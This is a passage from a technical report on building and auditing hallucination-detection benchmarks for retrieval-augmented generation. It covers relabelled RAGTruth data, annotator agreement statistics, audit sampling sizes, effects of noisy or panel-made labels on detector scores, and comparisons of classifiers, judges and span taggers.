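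Compared with the original annotations, the new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans. In 676 responses, the new labels include at least one error where the original annotators marked none. If nearly all the original hallucination labels were kept, the share of hallucinated responses rose from about 37% to about 62%.

Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 added spans by type:

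| Type of added error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 39% | The source calls Turkey the easiest place to enter Syria from; the response calls it a common route for joining a terrorist group |
| Wrong number or logic | 25% | An illness affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers; the response says 100 passengers and 5 crew |
| Inference stated as fact | 18% | A tentative legal analysis becomes a settled conclusion |
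| Prior knowledge | 8% | The source names a plaintiff "Joe Doe"; the response writes "John Doe" |
| Other | 10% | |

Both original annotators must have left many of the same errors unmarked, because random carelessness would have made them disagree more often. By the new labels, the original labels caught about 60% of the hallucinated responses. If two annotators each missed 40% at random, they would disagree on nearly half of the hallucinated responses, or about 30% of all responses. Niu and colleagues' annotators disagreed on only 8%. That figure covers the whole dataset, not just this split, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. Either the errors were hard to notice or the annotators had a more lenient standard than Yu and colleagues. The passengers and the plaintiff's name look like oversights, while some of the generalisations look more like a difference in standard.

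The new labels are also open to doubt. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 as both the number of cases the model flagged and the number where their labels differ from the originals. If both figures are right, the two reviewers never sided with the original annotators against the model, which would be surprising for any model. The reviewers saw only cases where the model disagreed with the original label, so they may have deferred to the model, as Arize's annotators seem to have deferred to the panel. It is also possible that the paper uses one number for two different things.

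A careful review should have overturned some of the model's objections and some of the original error labels. *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo* (2024), which tests a system called Acurai, gives an example of a mistaken label. Annotators marked "late 18th and early 20th century" as an error in a response, although it means the same as the source passage's "the late 1700s and the early 1900s". The paper also points out damaged contexts, such as cooking instructions that jump from step 1 to "tep 4". These faults are obvious, even though a company testing its own product has an interest in finding fault with the labels.

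### The items nobody disputes

The original annotators and the model gave the same label to each of the 1,129 undisputed responses in RAGTruth-Enhance, but those labels may still be wrong. If both missed an error, the response kept its clean label, and a detector that found the error would be penalized for a false alarm.

Yu and colleagues checked 70 of these responses at random and found the labels more than 98% accurate, which means at most one mistake. With one mistake in 70, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.3% to 7.7%, so the undisputed group could contain anywhere from three to nearly 90 wrong labels. Even 90 would be only about 3% of the whole dataset, so this small check usefully limits how many labels could be wrong. But that limit holds only if the reviewers read each context from scratch, looking for errors that two earlier labellers had missed, because a reviewer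 who skims a response that everyone else has passed will probably pass it too.

*LEMON* (2026) describes a much smaller check of labels that a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave to RAGTruth-style responses from three additional models. The spot check covered ten responses for each combination of model and task. Most of the judge's mistakes were false alarms, and clear misses were rare. Checks this small can reveal a common problem, such as too many flags on list-like answers, but they provide little evidence about rare ones. Even if a reviewer found no misses in ten responses, the true miss rate could be as high as 28%.

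The blind spot would be larger in LibreEval if Arize followed its own suggestion to have people label only the responses on which the judges disagreed. All three judges agreed on roughly 76% to 84% of the English responses, and people would see none of those.

### A medical study with several kinds of labeller

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) looked for errors that annotators missed even when they agreed. The answers they labelled came from chatbots and covered cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The labels concern factual errors, so annotators had no fixed context to check against and had to use their own knowledge or find sources. The first-pass annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical professions, and AI researchers. They labelled each answer in sections of roughly a paragraph.

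The main analysis covers 1,741 sections that contain claims. The first-pass annotators disagreed on 402 of them. They agreed on all the rest, and in only six did they agree that there was an error. Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors and sent 834 sections to adjudicators:

| Why the section went to adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 found an error | 389 |
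| The prompt was designed to induce an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| Annotators found an error and GPT-5 didn't | 8 |
| Total | 834 |

Medical experts and professional fact-checkers adjudicated the sections separately. The experts found errors in about 84% of them and the fact-checkers in about 75%. A single first-pass annotator had caught about 20% of the errors, measured against these decisions. GPT-5 had caught 71% of the errors the experts confirmed and 80% of those the fact-checkers confirmed, but the experts also found errors in 173 sections where GPT-5 had found none.

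GPT-5's measured precision depended heavily on the choice of reference labels. When Cecil and Freedman scored it on the sections where all first-pass annotators agreed, its precision was 2%, because those sections had only six labeled errors. Against the adjudicated labels, its precision was 90%. A dataset builder who trusted the first set of labels would have rejected a useful judge, even though most of the errors it flagged were real.

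These figures probably overstate GPT-5's performance, because its flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. An error that neither GPT-5 nor any annotator noticed is missing from the reference labels, so it can't count against either of them. Cecil and Freedman checked this with new runs of GPT-5 and with Gemini, whose flags had not gone to adjudication. Both precision and recall fell, but the new runs still caught far more errors than an individual annotator did.

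The expert adjudicators also read comments from annotators and GPT-5, and some who had first seen no error changed their minds after reading them. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive but wrong comment could mislead an adjudicator. But the adjudicators recorded a first judgment before reading the comments, and 35% of those judgments already reported a major error. So the comments can't account for all the errors that the first pass missed.

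Cecil and Freedman then tried the method on MedExpert, an older dataset of medical answers. The experts found errors in 78% of the sections that GPT-5 flagged and the original annotators had passed. Some of these errors may have been outside the scope of the original annotation, such as a miscategorised cheese in advice on what to eat during pregnancy. Others could have caused harm, including a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

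Annotators of RAG responses probably catch more than 20% of errors, because the context defines what counts as support. By Yu and colleagues' labels, RAGTruth's original annotations caught about 60% of the hallucinated responses. But in the medical study, people and models each found some errors that the other missed, so it is more useful to combine their findings than to choose one of them to supply the reference label. A later reviewer can weigh both.

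### High agreement with a low alpha

Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators agreed in 85% of paired judgments, yet their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15, where 0 is chance. Both numbers are correct. Alpha compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that would occur if someone shuffled all the labels at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

With two labels, if a share p of all labels is "error", the expected disagreement is about 2p(1 − p). The first two rows of this table use Cecil and Freedman's counts of paired judgments, and the third is an invented example with balanced labels.

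| | Both "error" | Both "no error" | Disagree | Agreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass annotators | 313 | 10,859 | 2,045 | 85% | 18% | 0.15 |
| Medical experts | 90 | 2 | 22 | 81% | 20% | 0.05 |
| Balanced example | 425 | 425 | 150 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |

The first-pass annotators' observed disagreement is 2,045 / 13,217 = 0.155. About 10.1% of their labels are "error", so the expected disagreement is 2 × 0.101 × 0.899 = 0.182, and alpha is 1 − 0.155 / 0.182 = 0.15. The annotators agreed 85% of the time, compared with 82% for two people who each marked 10% of sections at random.

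In the same counts, when one first-pass annotator marked an error, a second marked the same section only 23% of the time. Nearly all the agreement came from sections where neither marked an error, but a builder collecting hallucinations cares most about sections where at least one did.

The medical experts' alpha of 0.05 doesn't show that they were worse than the first-pass annotators, because they saw only sections in which someone suspected an error, and nearly all of those did contain one. Two experts who say "error" almost every time will often agree by chance, however good they are. With only 114 pairs, the 95% interval for their alpha is also wide, from −0.12 to 0.27. A builder who has people label only the split votes may get a similarly low alpha, which wouldn't be comparable with the alpha for a random sample.

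RAGTruth has the opposite problem. By Yu and colleagues' count, its original labels missed about 40% of the hallucinated responses, even though agreement of 91.8%, with 43% of responses hallucinated, gives an alpha of about 0.83, which would normally be a sign of good labels. Alpha corrects for one label being common, but it can't detect errors that both annotators miss. If a third of the labels in LibreEval's blind test were "hallucinated", the alpha between people and the panel was about 0.57, which is moderate agreement. That figure also doesn't show which side was right.

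For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, which measures agreement among three or more annotators after correcting for chance. If that score refers to the final two labels, with 35% of responses hallucinated, any two annotators agreed about 75% of the time and all three agreed about 63% of the time. LibreEval's judges were unanimous much more often on ordinary questions, but this is not evidence that they were more accurate, because LibreEval's contexts are far shorter and models often make the same mistakes.

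### An audit plan

Arize's two tests measure different things, but an audit can run both on the same responses. People first label each response blind. They then see the panel's label and explanation and can change their answer, and the builder keeps both answers. The first answer is an independent check on the panel. Comparing it with the second shows which errors people recognise once someone points them out, and how often they give up a correct label.

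The audit could run like this:

1. Draw responses at random from the whole dataset, including those on which the judges were unanimous. Sample natural and synthetic responses separately, and within each group sample "hallucinated" and "clean" labels separately.
2. Hide the judges' votes, the model that wrote the response, and whether a prompt requested an error.
3. Have two people label each response independently and highlight the evidence for supported and contradicted claims.
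4. Add some responses with planted errors that someone has confirmed are really there. The share that people catch gives a rough estimate of their sensitivity.
5. Reveal the panel's label and explanation, and record any change of mind.
6. Send every remaining disagreement, between the two people or between them and the panel, to a reviewer who didn't build the panel. The reviewer sees the competing labels in random order, with a written reason for each or for none.

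The size of the sample determines what the audit can show. The intervals below are 95% intervals for the share of wrong labels:

| Labels checked | Wrong labels found | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 70, as for RAGTruth-Enhance's undisputed cases | 1 | 0.3% to 7.7% |
| 100, as in LibreEval's blind test | 8 | 4% to 15% |
| 400 | 32 | 6% to 11% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 6.5% to 9.8% |

The interval from the blind test would mean that about 2,200 to 7,900 of LibreEval's 52,844 English labels are wrong. Checking 400 labels would narrow that range considerably, but going from 400 to 1,000 would help much less.

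Natural responses labelled "clean" need the largest sample, because there are so many that even a low error rate can hide many hallucinations. LibreEval has 1,984 natural English responses labelled "hallucinated" and 20,181 labelled "clean". Suppose people check 300 of the first group and find 225 labels correct, which implies about 1,490 true hallucinations. They also check 600 of the second group and find six missed hallucinations, or 1%. The confidence interval for that rate is about 0.5% to 2.2%, or between 90 and 440 missed hallucinations in the whole group. Even ignoring the uncertainty in the 1,490, the share of natural hallucinations the panel caught could be anywhere from 77% to 94%. Checking only 100 clean labels would probably have turned up one miss or none, which is too few for a useful estimate.

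If people also review extra split votes, the builder has to keep those separate when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose the judges were unanimous on 80% of responses, and people found 6 errors in a sample of 300 unanimous labels and 60 in a sample of 300 split ones. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 11%. Weighting each group by its share of the dataset gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. If people then corrected every split label in the dataset, about 1.6% of all labels would still be wrong, all of them unanimous, and the builder could estimate that remainder only from the unanimous sample.

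An audit of 1,500 random responses and 500 extra splits needs 4,000 human labels. At three minutes per label and $25 an hour, that costs about $5,000, not including the reviewer's pay. Arize collected at least 15,024 human labels, enough for more than three such audits. For a test set of a few thousand responses, having people check every label makes more sense.

The builder should then publish every individual label, the panel's votes, the final decision, the reviewer's reason, and the counts behind any agreement score. If someone later relabels the dataset, the old labels should stay next to the new ones so that users can see whether a label changed because somebody had missed an error or because the new annotators were stricter.

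## Benchmarking detectors on the finished dataset

Once people have checked the test labels, a builder can use the dataset to compare detectors. Choices at this stage can change a score by more than the difference between a good detector and a mediocre one. A sound procedure is:

1. Split the data by source document, so that each document appears only in the training set, the validation set or the test set.
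2. Remove near-duplicates that would otherwise fall into two of these sets.
3. Train detectors on the training set, and choose thresholds and prompts on the validation set.
4. Run each detector once on the test set.
5. Report sensitivity and specificity separately for natural and synthetic responses, for short and long contexts, and for each domain.

### Splitting by source document

Arize put 70% of LibreEval's English records in the training set and 15% each in the validation and test sets. It removed a record as a duplicate only if its question, context and response all exactly matched another record's. Repeated and reworded questions therefore stayed in the data and ended up in different sets. If the split was random, a test question with one other copy had a 70% chance of also being in the training set, and one with three other copies had a 97% chance.

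If responses to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, a detector can label the test responses from memory, without using the context. For example, it can learn from several labelled training responses to a question about MongoDB's regions that "115 regions" is clean and "40 new regions" is hallucinated. Memorizing these answers doesn't help it with documents it has never seen.

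Arize acknowledges that the repeated questions made the test set less useful for judging its fine-tuned detectors, so it relied on HaluEval instead. On HaluEval, its fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B had an F1 about 7% below that of an ordinary GPT-4o-mini. But most of HaluEval's wrong answers to questions can be identified by their length alone, so this result is weak evidence too. Arize could have split the data again by web page and retrained its detectors, since retraining a small detector takes little compute.

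Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) were more careful in *Beyond Document Grounding*. They built a dataset of errors in answers about code, tool output and documents, and split it by source. The code examples come from 53 software repositories, with 35 used only for training, six for validation and 12 for testing. The dataset never includes both the clean and the hallucinated version of the same code answer. They also threw out edits containing giveaway words such as "incorrect", and gave clean and hallucinated code examples the same prompt format so the format couldn't reveal the label.

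Splitting by page may not be enough for technical documentation, which often repeats whole paragraphs across pages. A builder can group contexts that share most of their wording, then assign each group to one set. Holding out entire websites is a harder test. LibreEval's English data has more than one site each for health, science and technology, so a builder could hold out one site from each of those domains. Finance, law and business have only one site each, so holding it out would remove that domain from training.

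### Choosing thresholds

Many detectors return a score and flag a response when the score passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the test set, because error rates differed between their validation and test sets. They acknowledge that this may make the scores optimistic. Tuning on the test set helped only the detectors with adjustable thresholds, such as their fine-tuned Mistral model. Their plain judge answers yes or no, so it did not benefit, and its narrow lead on TRIVIA+ (an F1 of 0.694 against 0.663) would probably be wider if the thresholds had been chosen on separate data.

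A judge can also have a threshold. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) uses the probability that a judge assigns to the answer "True" as the judge's score. It selects each judge's prompt on training data and its threshold on validation data, so neither choice uses the test set.

The threshold with the best F1 depends on how common errors are. If the validation set has a much higher share of errors than live traffic, that threshold will flag too many responses. A builder who doesn't know the live error rate can instead choose a threshold by its false alarm rate, such as flagging 1% of clean responses, because that rate doesn't change with the share of errors.

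### How the share of errors changes a score

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. If 90 of 1,000 responses are hallucinated, it catches about 77 of them and wrongly flags 91 of the 910 clean ones. Fewer than half of its flags are right. The same detector looks excellent on a balanced test set:

| Share of responses hallucinated | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
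|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 33%, as in LibreEval's English data | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 9%, as in its natural English responses | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| 3% | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

To keep a precision of 0.89 when 9% of responses are bad, the detector would need a specificity of 0.99, which means raising a tenth as many false alarms. A detector that does well on a dataset full of synthetic errors can therefore frustrate users with false alarms on real responses.

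A good detector can also have a low F1. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a general detector called Jev on several benchmarks, including a version of RAGTruth with multi-turn conversations. On that version, Jev nearly always scored hallucinated examples higher than clean ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.976, but its F1 was only 0.522. The test has just 12 hallucinated examples, so catching all 12 with 22 false alarms would produce that F1.

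When errors are common, a detector can have a high F1 even if it can't tell hallucinated responses from sound ones. *SIRIN* (2026), which describes a toolkit of detectors, reports that a fine-tuned DeBERTa model had an F1 of 0.783 on RAGTruth's descriptions of businesses but a ROC-AUC of 0.490, slightly worse than guessing. Flagging every response would give about the same F1 if 64% were hallucinated. On RAGTruth's questions, where errors are much rarer, the same type of model had a far better ROC-AUC of 0.816 but an F1 of only 0.514.

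Every table of F1 scores should include the score of a detector that flags everything. Dataset builders should also publish each detector's sensitivity and specificity, so that users can calculate its precision at the hallucination rate in their own data.

### Scores by length, domain and origin

Chen and colleagues found that every detector did worse on TRIVIA+ contexts of more than 5,000 characters. One of them, SelfCheckGPT, has a model answer the question several more times and checks whether the original response agrees with the new ones. The "few-shot" judge has three worked examples in its prompt, and the "optimised" judge uses a version of that prompt rewritten by Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

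| F1 by context length | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Few-shot judge | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Optimised judge | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| SelfCheckGPT (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| Share of responses hallucinated | 40.0% | 36.6% | 27.8% |

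The last row shows that errors are rarer in the long contexts, which lowers F1 even if a detector works equally well on them. The plain judge's overall sensitivity was 0.82 and its specificity about 0.71. If those rates held at every length, its F1 would fall from about 0.73 on short contexts to 0.64 on long ones. Its actual drop was the same size, 0.09, so there is no sign that long contexts made this judge worse.

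The fine-tuned model's F1 fell by 0.22, and the changing share of errors explains only about 0.09 of that. The rest probably reflects real difficulty, though the model's training may be partly responsible. Chen and colleagues left out the longest 16% of training examples because they took too much memory, so the model had little practice with long contexts. These figures are rough because the test set has only 645 responses, of which about 200 should have long contexts.

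F1 scores are also hard to compare across domains. In TRIVIA+, errors are more than three times as common in paragraph-reasoning questions as in questions about COVID research. A detector with the same sensitivity and specificity in both domains would have a much lower F1 on the COVID questions. Comparing sensitivity and specificity directly avoids this problem.

Dividing the results into small groups makes sensitivity estimates less certain. A domain with 200 natural responses and an error rate of 9% has only 18 errors, so a measured sensitivity of 85% would be uncertain by about 16 points. LibreEval's test set may also be too small for some comparisons. Arize lists 3,444 LibreEval test examples, although 15% of the English data would be about 7,900. If they have the same mix as the English data, only about 130 are natural errors, and sensitivity on them would be uncertain by about six points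 even before dividing by domain.

### What wrong reference labels do to scores

Chen and colleagues scored five detectors on the same TRIVIA+ test responses with five sets of labels. One set came from people and another from the plain judge, which was wrong on about 25% of responses. The other three were copies of the human labels with 15% changed to be wrong. The wrong labels came from particular annotators who had disagreed with the majority in one set, from randomly chosen dissenting votes in another, and from random flips in the third.

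| Measured F1 | SelfCheckGPT | Plain judge | Few-shot judge | Optimised judge | Fine-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Plain judge's labels | 0.763 | Not scored | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |
| Particular annotators' dissents | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Random dissenting votes | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |

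Detectors score highest against the judge's labels, even though those labels contain the most mistakes, because a detector is marked correct when it repeats one of the judge's mistakes. Randomly flipped labels lower every score because the flips have no pattern for a detector to match.

Random flips are the less harmful kind of error for a comparison. If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, a detector with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

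a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

For the plain judge, 0.749 × 0.85 + 0.251 × 0.15 = 0.674, close to the 0.664 that the researchers measured. Subtracting one detector's formula from another's shows that the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels flipped. With 15% of labels flipped, a true gap of ten points becomes seven. The better detector should still score higher, though confirming this takes a larger test set. That ranking isn't guaranteed when the labels come from a judge.

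Wrong training labels did much less damage. The judge's labels lowered the fine-tuned Mistral model's F1 by 0.02, and the other three noisy sets lowered it by 0.025 to 0.032. The few-shot judge's score hardly changed, since it uses only three labelled examples. With 645 test responses, chance could explain much of these losses. The judge's labels had more mistakes than the other noisy sets but did no more harm, which is mildly encouraging for anyone training on panel labels.

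### Why panel labels favour detectors like the panel

The more closely a detector resembles the judge, the more its F1 rises when it is scored on the judge's labels instead of human labels. The few-shot and optimised judges use the same model as the judge and similar instructions, and their F1 rose by about 0.24. SelfCheckGPT uses the same model in a different way and gained 0.09. The fine-tuned Mistral model, trained on human labels, gained only 0.045. The five detectors were within 0.031 of each other on human labels, so nearly all of the apparent differences came from the judge's labels.

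A panel makes fewer mistakes than that judge, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. Suppose a panel is right on 92 of 100 responses, and two detectors are tested against its labels:

| | Truly right | Mistakes shared with the panel | Measured as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90 | 0.8, as expected if unrelated | 83.6 |
| Detector B | 88 | 6 | 92 |
| Perfect detector | 100 | 0 | 92 |

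Detector B is worse than detector A, but it scores more than eight points higher and gets the same score as a perfect detector. It is impossible to detect this problem from the panel's labels, however large the test set is.

Members of the panel have an even more direct advantage. When Arize tested general models on LibreEval, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Arize suggests that they may have benefited from having written many of the questions and responses. They had also cast two of the three votes that decided the right answers. In any two-to-one vote, two of the three judges agree with the final label, so if the panel is unanimous on a share u of responses, its average member agrees with the label on

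u + (2/3)(1 − u)

of them. On natural default questions, where u was 90.6%, that is 96.9%. If all three judges tossed coins, each one's votes would still match the majority 75% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude may really be the best detectors in the test, but LibreEval's labels can't show it.

A detector trained on panel labels can also learn the panel's biases, so its score on a panel-labelled test set may be too high. Human annotators should label the test set if the comparison includes a panel member, a closely related model, or a model trained on the panel's votes.

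Detectors can also agree with a panel because they share its definition of an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares seven model judges with human labels on open-domain questions. Judges told to check strict faithfulness to a reference answer tended to penalise correct extra detail. Asking about factual correctness instead greatly reduced this bias for most of them, and the more capable models were not always less biased. In a RAG dataset, however, unsupported extra detail should count as an error. Every judge and detector should therefore be given the definition used for the reference labels, because otherwise the test partly measures whether a detector happens to use the same definition.

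### The same detectors on relabelled RAGTruth

Two teams have relabelled parts of RAGTruth and found many more errors, which makes it possible to see how much detector scores depend on the labels. LettuceDetect, a small model that marks unsupported words, was trained on RAGTruth's original labels. Yu and colleagues built RT4CHART, a claim-by-claim detector, and also produced RAGTruth-Enhance.

| | Original RAGTruth | RAGTruth++ | RAGTruth-Enhance |
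|---|---|---|---|
| Test responses | About 2,700 | 408 | 2,675 |
| Tasks | Questions, summaries, business descriptions | Questions, summaries | Questions, summaries, business descriptions |
| LettuceDetect, F1 | 0.792 (2025) | 0.371 | 0.681 |
| RT4CHART, F1 | Not reported | 0.776 | 0.845 |

The two tests use nearly the same responses, so LettuceDetect's fall from 0.792 to 0.681 comes mainly from the change in labels. A smaller model could explain some of the difference, because the 0.792 is for the large version and Yu and colleagues don't say which size they ran. LettuceDetect had learned not to flag many errors that the original annotators left unmarked. These count as misses under the new labels, and its sensitivity on RAGTruth-Enhance is only 0.545, although 91% of its flags are right.

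Both the labels and the responses differ in RAGTruth++, so either could contribute to the much lower score there. RAGTruth++ has no business descriptions, the task on which F1 tends to be highest. On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART had an F1 of 0.927 for business descriptions, 0.806 for questions and 0.740 for summaries. The average of the last two is 0.773, almost the same as its 0.776 on RAGTruth++, so the choice of responses can explain RT4CHART's whole drop from 0.845.

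It probably can't explain all of LettuceDetect's drop, which is more than four times as large. The original annotators had marked only 86 error spans in these 408 responses, so at most 21% of the responses counted as hallucinated by the standard LettuceDetect had learned. LettuceDetect's published scores imply that it flagged no more than a quarter of the responses, so it seems to have still been applying that standard. Running it on the 408 responses and scoring its output against each set of labels would show how much of the drop is due to the labels.

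A better detector can also score lower on the old labels. RAGTruth-Enhance has 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as the original RAGTruth. If it kept nearly all the original hallucination labels, a detector that matched the new labels perfectly would have a precision of about 0.60 against the old ones and an F1 of 0.75, below LettuceDetect's 0.792.

Relabelling doesn't remove the effect of error frequency either. About 62% of responses in RAGTruth-Enhance seem to be hallucinated, and flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.77. With that share, the other published scores imply these balanced accuracies:

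| On RAGTruth-Enhance | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | Balanced accuracy (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 | 0.75 |
| Vectara's commercial detector | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 | 0.74 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.681 | 0.73 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 0.663 | 0.992 | 0.795 | 0.58 |
| Flagging everything | 0.62 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

RT4CHART's large lead in F1 almost disappears. It catches many more errors than Vectara's detector or LettuceDetect, but it wrongly flags about 43% of clean responses, compared with about 12% for Vectara's detector and about 9% for LettuceDetect. Yu and colleagues argue that missing a hallucination can be worse than checking an extra response, which is reasonable for an audit. For live traffic with few errors, RT4CHART would be the worst choice of the three. Yu and colleagues also describe its performance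 as broadly stable when GLM-4.7 replaces GPT-4o mini, but on this test the GLM version flagged about 93% of responses.

Published RAGTruth scores can be based on different training data, tasks and metrics, as well as different labels. For this reason, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes no direct comparison with earlier detectors.

### The main kinds of detector

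| Kind | How it works | What one check costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A model trained for the task scores the whole response | One pass through a small model |
| Span tagger | A trained model marks the unsupported words | One pass through a small model |
| Prompted judge | A general model follows written instructions | One call to a large model |
| Claim-by-claim checker | A model splits the response and checks each claim | Many calls |
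| Probe | A small classifier uses the internal activations of an open model | One or two passes through an open model, with access to its internals |

Tamber and colleagues (2025) ran the widest comparison of classifiers and judges, using four sets of summaries with human labels. All the judges in this table used the same prompt for whole summaries. The last column shows the average when Llama-3.3-70B first split each summary into claims.

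| Balanced accuracy, % | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average | Average by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110M) | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| AlignScore (355M) | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| MiniCheck (355M) | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 | 62.5 | 68.8 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8 | 63.7 | 57.1 | 51.3 | 58.2 | 67.8 |
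| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.2 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 58.8 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78.4 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 58.3 | 75.3 | 70.8 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 | 73.0 |

No detector performs best on every dataset. HHEM and GPT-4o are at a disadvantage on FaithBench because they helped select its passages. AggreFact's summaries come from models older than ChatGPT.

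Splitting text into claims helped most of the weaker models and hurt the stronger ones. Shorter inputs probably help small classifiers because they have trouble checking several facts at once. Strong judges have less room to improve, and each extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. The effect of splitting is easier to isolate for the classifiers, because the judges' prompts also changed. Splitting also used a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes far more compute to run than the 110-million-parameter classifier whose score it improved by about one point.

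### Classifiers and judges in 2026

A small model with suitable training can now beat a much more general one. *SIRIN* reports these results on RAGTruth's test responses, with F1 first and ROC-AUC in brackets:

| | Questions | Summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 0.489 (0.802) | 0.275 (0.622) | 0.826 (0.796) |
| Probe using attention pooling | 0.606 (0.869) | 0.572 (0.828) | 0.836 (0.853) |
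| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 0.600 (0.888) | 0.573 (0.820) | 0.862 (0.868) |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.439 (0.761) | 0.411 (0.642) | 0.751 (0.790) |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.714 (0.935) | 0.716 (0.918) | 0.910 (0.934) |

Fine-tuning moved Qwen3-4B from last or near-last place to first on all three tasks. If the model was trained on RAGTruth's own labels, part of the gain may come from learning the original annotators' standard, as with LettuceDetect. A prompted model cannot learn which errors those annotators overlooked. Testing on the relabelled responses would show how much of the lead remains.

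*FlashAttention with Statistics* compares nine prompted judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card. Qwen3.5-9B was the best on all three datasets, but its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.786 to 0.909 depending on the dataset.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the older judge scores probably understate how well a prompted model can now detect hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 had a very low false alarm rate on real peer reviews with only a prompt, which also suggests this.

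### Span taggers

The original LettuceDetect passes the context, question and response through a small language model and classifies each token of the response as supported or not. The 2026 version, by Kovács and colleagues, is a two-billion-parameter model that instead lists the unsupported phrases and gives a type for each. A program then finds those phrases in the response. The new model can take 32,768 tokens at once, enough for several files of code.

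On RAGTruth with its original labels, the new model's F1 for whole responses is 0.818, compared with 0.792 for the older version. RAG-HAT, an eight-billion-parameter detector from 2024, still has the highest published score in the comparison, at 0.839. Prompted GPT-4 scored only 0.634 in 2024. Finding the exact hallucinated words is harder than flagging a response, and the new model's F1 for overlap with the marked text is 0.574.

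The gap is much wider on answers containing code. The new model's span F1 is 0.60, compared with 0.17 for the old model and at most 0.22 for two large judges, Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B and gpt-oss-120b. Half of these answers are hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a response-level F1 of 0.67. Only the newly trained models clearly beat that. MiniCheck only matches it, with a sensitivity of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50.

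Part of this advantage comes from the design of the test. Correct code often contains new lines that aren't in the repository, and the judges treated many of these as unsupported. The new detector had trained on synthetic errors from the same program that made the test errors, while the others hadn't. Its F1 for whole responses is 0.974 on synthetic errors in Wikipedia answers, but 0.818 on RAGTruth's natural errors. So it is a strong detector on its own benchmark, but there is little evidence that it beats a large judge on natural coding errors.

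Detectors also seem to need training data specific to answers based on tool output. *ToolHACE* (2026) compares LettuceDetect, used without further training, to simple classifiers trained on the paper's own examples. The best results came from classifiers that score each token.

### Claim-by-claim and entity-by-entity checkers

RT4CHART's main advantage is that it shows which claim failed and the evidence against it. Yu and colleagues report an 83% improvement in F1 over the best competing detector for flagging responses on RAGTruth++, from 0.424 to 0.776. But one direct prompt to GPT-4o mini, the model RT4CHART uses, already had an F1 of 0.727. Splitting the response and checking the pieces added only about 0.05 to that score, but it raised span F1, which measures how well a detector locates the error, from 0.081 to 0.404.

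Checking claims this way takes many more calls. A response with five claims and a context with three chunks needs 15 local checks and five full-context checks, in addition to splitting the response into claims. With GPT-4o mini, checking a million responses would cost around $10,400.

*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checks names, numbers and noun phrases instead of claims. The method finds the most relevant passage for each one and measures how well the wording, meaning and figures match. It then repeats the comparison after small changes, such as removing the best passage or stripping punctuation, because a coincidental match is less likely to persist. These scores provide the training labels for a single model, which does the final detection in one step. With Llama-2-13B, it reached a ROC-AUC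 of 0.879.

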